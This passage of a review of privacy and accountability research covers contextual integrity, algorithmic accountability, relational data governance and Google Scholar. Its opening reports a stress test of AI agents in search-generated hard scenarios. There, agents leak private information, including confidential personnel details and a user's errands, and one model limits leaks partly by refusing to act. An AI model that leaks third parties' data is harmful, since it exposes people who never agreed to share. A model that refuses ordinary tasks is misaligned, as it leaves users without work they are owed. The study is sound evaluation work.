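Gemini 3.1 Pro performed best on the tasks but was the worst at withholding information, so a buyer could learn little about an agent's discretion from its success rate. GPT-5.4 limited its leaks partly by refusing to act. A search program created the scenarios by varying 28 everyday requests and favouring versions in which other AI agents completed the task and leaked information. The scenarios are therefore harder than normal, and these rates do not estimate what happens in ordinary use. Developers have since released newer models.

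In a smaller trial the agents had to operate the apps themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced something, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. In one run, Nora wanted a status update, and the user asked Opus to send her the remaining items on a to-do list. Opus sent her all 12, including errands involving a vet, a plumber and a dry-cleaner.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's criticism also applies to this test. It uses lists of forbidden items in place of norms, and Goel and Gurevych acknowledge that judgments about what to share vary between cultures and organisations. In another leak they found, an agent put confidential personnel information about three employees into an update for a colleague, which nobody is likely to defend. The message to Nora is more debatable, because the user did ask for the remaining items, and whether it was appropriate to tell Nora about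 the vet depends on who she is.

Goel and Gurevych reduced leaks with simple instructions that told three agents to name the recipient, and the norms that suited that recipient, before writing anything. The average leak rate in attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, while the share of tasks in which the agents passed on everything needed rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. A separate filter that deleted private-looking items did much worse because it did not account for what the task required and removed necessary items too.

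An instruction to read only the necessary fields, which is ordinary data minimisation, cut leaks to 19.0%, nearly as low as with contextual integrity. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that agents need this particular theory than that they can be more careful.

### Harmful habits and unsettled norms

A theory that starts from existing norms may provide little basis for objecting to a harmful practice that has become normal. In *What's Privacy Good for?*, Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) give the example of posting photos online. They argue that once everyone does it, the theory provides no grounds for objecting to it, even after new AI tools make it possible to turn the photos into fake pornography.

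Making the fake is itself a new flow of information, which weakens the example. Someone takes a picture that its owner posted for friends and uses it on terms that neither she nor her friends accepted. The theory also gives grounds for condemning old norms. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call a norm illegitimate if it undermines the purposes of its setting, and Nissenbaum has written that norms may reveal "the oppressive victories of some interests over others".

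Even so, contextual integrity is better at judging an old practice than at noticing one, because a practice draws scrutiny when it breaks a norm, and one that everyone is used to breaks none. Sivan-Sevilla and colleagues condemn web tracking mainly because it defies what users expect, but after decades of tracking many users may expect it. The case against it would then have to rest on the purpose of health sites, and on whether people who know that advertisers are watching will avoid looking up their symptoms. That argument seems strong for healthcare but is harder to make for a search engine or a social network, where people disagree about its purpose.

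Gajavalli and colleagues would start from harms instead of norms. They asked 400 students which of 14 harms they feared from AI that inferred personal data. This approach can identify harmful practices that people have grown used to, provided they can see the harm. It would be a poor replacement for norms, since people often cannot know in advance what a company will do with their data, but it would be useful for deciding which old practices to examine.

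AI agents raise the opposite problem, because some of what they do is so new that no norm exists. At a workshop that Jenkins and colleagues describe, some experts wanted to discard contextual integrity and start again, while others thought its basic idea was sound but needed new methods. In one of their examples, an agent gives a user's address to a restaurant while trying to book a table. The booking fails and the agent tries elsewhere, but the first restaurant still has the address.

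Mussgnug offers a partial answer, arguing that people are too quick to assume that no existing rules apply to new technology. An agent that writes to a user's manager is acting in a workplace, which already has norms about what managers should hear. Most of the AgentCIBench scenarios also take place in settings with existing norms. The answer works less well when agents deal with other agents, or when one agent remembers and combines information from several parts of a person's life.

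Engelmann and Nissenbaum acknowledge that norms do not cover every flow of information, and that without them the theory may not determine whether a flow is appropriate. People can still ask, they add, whether the flow serves the purposes of its setting. That is enough in the restaurant example, since holding a table doesn't require a home address. For an agent that manages someone's work, health and family life together, people would first have to agree on which setting's purposes should count.

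## Accountability and power in algorithmic systems

In 1996, Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it easier for people to escape blame for harm, and she described four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) examined how machine learning had affected each barrier. Its four authors, who include Nissenbaum, thank DLI for its support.

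### Four barriers

An invented case can show how the barriers combine. Rosa cleans offices for several employers, and her pay changes from week to week. A city agency uses a model to detect fraud in housing benefit. The model flags her uneven pay as a sign of hidden income, and the agency's software stops her payments.

Rosa first has to find out who made the mistake. Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands". In 1996 these were mainly the teams who wrote different parts of a program and the makers of the other software and hardware it relied on. Machine learning adds the people who collect the data, define the task, choose the model and monitor it in use. Many developers also start with a general-purpose model that another company has trained, and many people contributed to that model too. The agency can therefore blame its contractor, the contractor can blame the agency's data,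 and both can blame the firm that trained the original model. Cooper and colleagues think people can overcome the technical challenge of tracing such errors.

The contractor may reply that all software has bugs. Nissenbaum objected that this excuse presents errors as natural hazards even when they come from careless work. Machine learning makes the excuse more believable, because even a good model makes some mistakes. If the fraud model were right 94% of the time, it would get about 600 of every 10,000 claims wrong, and the contractor could say it always expected some cases like Rosa's. But the expected error rate does not explain why anyone thought uneven pay was a good sign of fraud. Cooper and colleagues treat such faulty assumptions as human errors, and give the example of models that try to identify criminals by their physical features.

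The agency may instead tell Rosa that the computer stopped her benefit. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, because the bullet causes the injury but has no intent. Cooper and colleagues argue that people make the same mistake when they call systems intelligent or talk about "accountable algorithms".

Developers can also blame mathematics. When critics found bias in Northpointe's risk-assessment tool, the company replied that different measures of fairness were incompatible, and pointed to one on which its tool showed no bias. Other developers blame chance, since training the same model on the same data in a different order can change its results. But people decide what error rate to accept and whether to release a model that varies so much. A developer can also switch between excuses. If Rosa rejects the error rate as an explanation, the contractor can call her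 case a bug, then return to the error rate if she rejects that too.

The last barrier is ownership without liability. The contractor owns the model and collects the fees, but its contract disclaims responsibility for errors. Software companies already used such terms in 1996. Some now also refuse outside audits by calling their systems trade secrets, so Rosa's lawyer may be unable to inspect the model. Companies can also blame the user, as Cooper and colleagues say happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. Rosa's caseworker could be blamed for not questioning the model, even if the software never showed him why it had flagged her.

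Cooper and colleagues illustrate these excuses but do not count how often they succeed, so their account is more useful for explaining failures of accountability than for judging how common they are.

### Who owes an answer to whom

Nissenbaum's original account, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, held that people deserve blame when their faulty actions cause harm, and that they are accountable when they step forward to answer for it. Cooper and colleagues add the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what it did to the forum, which could be a regulator, an oversight committee or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face penalties.

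This "relational" approach helps when blame is hard to assign, because a society can decide in advance who must be accountable. That society has to settle four questions, which might have the following answers in Rosa's case.

| Question | A possible answer | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Who must answer? | The head of the agency and the contractor | Each can blame someone else |
| For what? | Rosa's lost benefit, and the choice to treat uneven pay as suspicious | Both can call the error unavoidable |
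| To whom? | Rosa, other claimants with uneven pay, and groups that represent them | The whole group faced the risk, but perhaps only Rosa can prove a loss |
| Under which circumstances? | Whenever the agency stops a payment, it must give its reasons and hear a challenge | The contractor keeps the model secret |

Cooper and colleagues want professional standards for reusing models, and audits at each stage of development instead of one at the end. An early audit might have caught the assumption about uneven pay. For harms that many people contribute to, they favour strict liability, which makes a party pay compensation even without proof that it did anything wrong. They would place it on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. In Rosa's case that is probably the agency, which could have had a caseworker check before it stopped her money. But an agency worried about claims might give up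 a model that made fewer mistakes than its staff.

They take some hope from research on algorithmic fairness. Many computer scientists worked on training methods that correct for biased data, when they could have dismissed discrimination as an unavoidable bug. This is good evidence that a profession can raise its standards, but weaker evidence that people like Rosa will get answers. Nissenbaum herself had complained four years earlier, with Powles, that the focus on measurable fairness distracted from larger questions.

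The European Union has since adopted strict liability for some harms from AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. Someone injured by a defective system will not have to prove that its maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would probably not help Rosa, whose loss is purely financial. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made carelessness easier to prove in cases involving other harms, but the European Commission abandoned it in 2025.

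### Who decides when an inference is good enough

The dispute over Rosa's pay is partly about what counts as good evidence. Engelmann and Nissenbaum ask who sets the standards for AI inferences, whose interests those standards serve and what gives anyone the authority to set them. Standards differ between fields. Experimental scientists, for example, try to prove a claim false, while people who build computer models often care most about accurate predictions.

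A developer usually trains a model on one set of data, checks it on a second and reports its accuracy on a third. This can hide past injustice in decisions about benefit claims. If caseworkers used to suspect people with irregular pay, and the developer treats their decisions as the correct answers, a model that copies their prejudice will get a high accuracy score.

Such inferences are already common. Engelmann and Nissenbaum report that AI models assess the employability of millions of job applicants a year from video interviews, and that lenders use AI to infer who will repay a loan. Their case against privacy nihilism also draws on history. Privacy advocates feared computerised government records in the 1970s and 1980s, and state surveillance in the 2000s, but lawmakers kept special protections for sensitive types of data.

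History is only partly reassuring, because today's models can infer much more than a clerk who combined two sets of records. A strict standard of evidence could also block useful tools that nobody fully understands yet. One solution is to ask for stronger evidence when the consequences are worse. For example, a warning that leads a caseworker to phone Rosa would need less evidence than one that stops her benefit.

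### How one person's data affects another

Privacy law tends to protect the people who supply data, but the data may harm other people. Viljoen (2021) builds her argument in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* on this gap. She released a draft in November 2020, around the time of her DLI fellowship, when American lawmakers were working on privacy legislation. According to a review of the draft in Jotwell, an online journal that recommends legal scholarship, members of Congress had produced nine proposals for broad privacy laws since 2018, and 28 states had introduced 42 bills. Viljoen thought the main ideas for reform shared a flaw.

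Her central example is an invented company that makes software to recognise tattoos. The FBI had shared pictures of prisoners' tattoos with 19 companies and academic groups to test such technology. In the example, Adam, a former gang member, posts photos of his tattoos on a site for enthusiasts and labels them as gang signs to help identify other members. The company buys the site and trains its software on the photos. Police then use the software to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Nobody asked for Ben's consent, although Adam had agreed to all of this.

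Viljoen calls Adam's relationship with the company "vertical" and his relationship with Ben "horizontal". Consent laws deal with the vertical relationship. An assessor applying contextual integrity can also miss Ben at first, because he is not the subject, sender or recipient of Adam's photos. The assessor should notice him when asking who loses from the new flow.

Viljoen thinks it is misleading to call the harm to Ben a side effect, like pollution, as an economist might. A factory owner would get rid of the smoke if it cost nothing, but a data company makes much of its money by using what it learns from some people to predict or influence others. That is also why one person's refusal achieves so little. A company may infer that a woman is pregnant from what she has in common with other pregnant women, even if she keeps her pregnancy out of every app she uses.

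Some reformers want companies to pay people for their data. That would give Adam some money and Ben nothing, and poorer people would feel the most pressure to sell. Others want stronger rights to refuse, but Adam does not want to refuse. Neither reform deals with the unequal risks that data can create. In another of Viljoen's examples, a homeowner installs a doorbell camera and shares its alerts with the police. The camera covers both her white neighbour and her Black neighbour, but sharing the alerts exposes the Black neighbour to a greater risk of violence.

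Viljoen proposes that people govern such data collectively. She imagines a company and a public water authority that each record how every household in a dry region uses water. The company wants to sell what it learns, while the authority wants to share water fairly in a drought. A law based on consent or payment treats the two alike. Viljoen would judge them by whether the households have a real say in what the data are used for. If they do, she would even let the authority make collection compulsory. If too many households opted out, the authority would plan badly, and the poorest and driest districts would suffer most.

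She discusses several institutions that could do this work:

- Statistical agencies could get secure access to companies' data by law.
- A company could keep exclusive use of its data for a fixed number of years, much as a drug company does with a patent, before a public trust took over. Andrea Nahles, a former leader of Germany's Social Democrats, proposed this.
- A city could run a trust for its residents' data, as Barcelona has done.
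- Workers could pool their own records to document wage theft or unsafe conditions.

Viljoen warns that private data trusts often represent only the people who supply the data. Such a trust would give Adam a vote but again exclude Ben.

The main objection is that compulsory collection violates people's dignity, however good the purpose. Water records reveal when someone gets up, washes and goes to bed, and a resident may not want the state to know this. Viljoen accepts these interests and would keep some individual rights, such as protection against being identified from statistics meant to describe a whole population. But she denies that one household's objection should decide whether its data is collected, because its choice affects everyone else's water.

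This is a reasonable answer for water but less convincing for policing. A public agency shared the prisoners' tattoos, and immigration officers in the same government bought phone location data to find people to arrest. Voters can support such practices, especially when the people at risk are few or cannot vote. Viljoen would reply that she uses "democracy" to mean people relating to one another as equals, which rules out oppressing a minority even if most people approve. In that case, Ben's safety depends on courts and firm limits on the use of data at least as much as on a vote. She mentions constitutional limits and strict rules on what data may be used for, but says much less about how they would restrain the police than about how public bodies could use data well.

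### How Google came to rank researchers

Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic work, became powerful without universities deciding that it should. DLI's study of it began with a workshop paper, *Private Companies and Scholarly Infrastructure* (2019), by Jake Goldenfein, Sebastian Benthall, Daniel Griffin and Eran Toch. Goldenfein and Griffin published a fuller version, *Google Scholar*, in 2022.

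After the Second World War, scientists were publishing more than librarians could summarise. Eugene Garfield, an American information scientist, proposed sorting papers by the earlier work they cited, which a machine could do without understanding the contents. His company launched a citation index in 1964, and in 1972 he described a way to rank journals by their average number of citations per article. This figure, the Journal Impact Factor, was a tool for libraries and publishers, but universities and funders began to judge individual researchers by it, despite repeated warnings.

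Google Scholar opened in 2004 and added citation counts to its results two years later. Large publishers let it index their collections from about 2009, partly because so many researchers were using it. In 2011 it introduced profiles that show each researcher's h-index. Someone with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers that each have at least 20 citations. Anyone can look up a researcher's h-index in seconds without a subscription.

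Goldenfein and Griffin analyse the change with "Handoff", a method that Nissenbaum and Deirdre Mulligan developed for studying what changes when a task passes from one kind of actor to another, even if the task seems the same. Here the task is measuring research. The impact factor was also a commercial product with many faults, but people with access to the database can see which journals it covers, and researchers have reproduced its figures. Google does not reveal exactly what its index contains or how it ranks results, and it shows no more than 1,000 results per search.

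Outside tests suggest that Google Scholar ranks papers mainly by citations. This probably helps papers that are already well known, since people are more likely to read and cite what they see first. The citation counts also favour some subjects. Google Scholar finds roughly twice as many citations for engineers as two rival databases do, but only about 50% more in the physical and life sciences, and it does not adjust for the difference. Researchers cannot challenge a missing citation or a low ranking.

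Google Scholar carries no advertising, and Goldenfein and Griffin found no sign that it earns money directly. When they asked whether Google used data about Scholar's users commercially, Google refused to answer. A formal request under European privacy law established only that Google's ordinary terms and privacy policy apply. Google may therefore use the data to make money elsewhere, but this does not prove that it does.

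Goldenfein and Griffin argue that the danger for universities is a loss of autonomy. Academics have traditionally claimed the right to judge one another's work, and to do that properly they need to know how the judging works. Goldenfein and Griffin object that academics can examine and change peer review but not Google's system. They admit that peer review is often biased, and they do not claim that it always produces better judgments than citation counts.

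There is strong evidence that Google Scholar is hard to inspect, but weaker evidence that it decides careers. For the second claim, Goldenfein and Griffin relied on conversations and on the fact that employers ask for Google Scholar data on many job application forms. They did not survey hiring or promotion committees.

Alberto Martín-Martín, who has studied the size of Google Scholar's index, praised Goldenfein and Griffin's paper but wanted more self-criticism. He argued that academics let companies take over by not accepting responsibility for managing their own records. Goldenfein and Griffin partly agree, writing that universities largely failed to build their own measurement tools when more research became free to read, which left Google and commercial publishers to do it. Legal help may be slow to arrive. Goldenfein argues in the LPE Project's *Law Metrics and the Scholarly Economy*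 that the law still lacks a useful way to describe this kind of unaccountable power.

Griffin deleted his Google Scholar profile and stopped using the service in December 2021. One person leaving makes little difference, as with the data companies Viljoen discusses. Hiring committees could do more if they stopped asking for the figures, but they would then have to spend longer reading candidates' work. What Goldenfein and Griffin heard from such committees suggests that the richer universities are the ones that have the money to do this.
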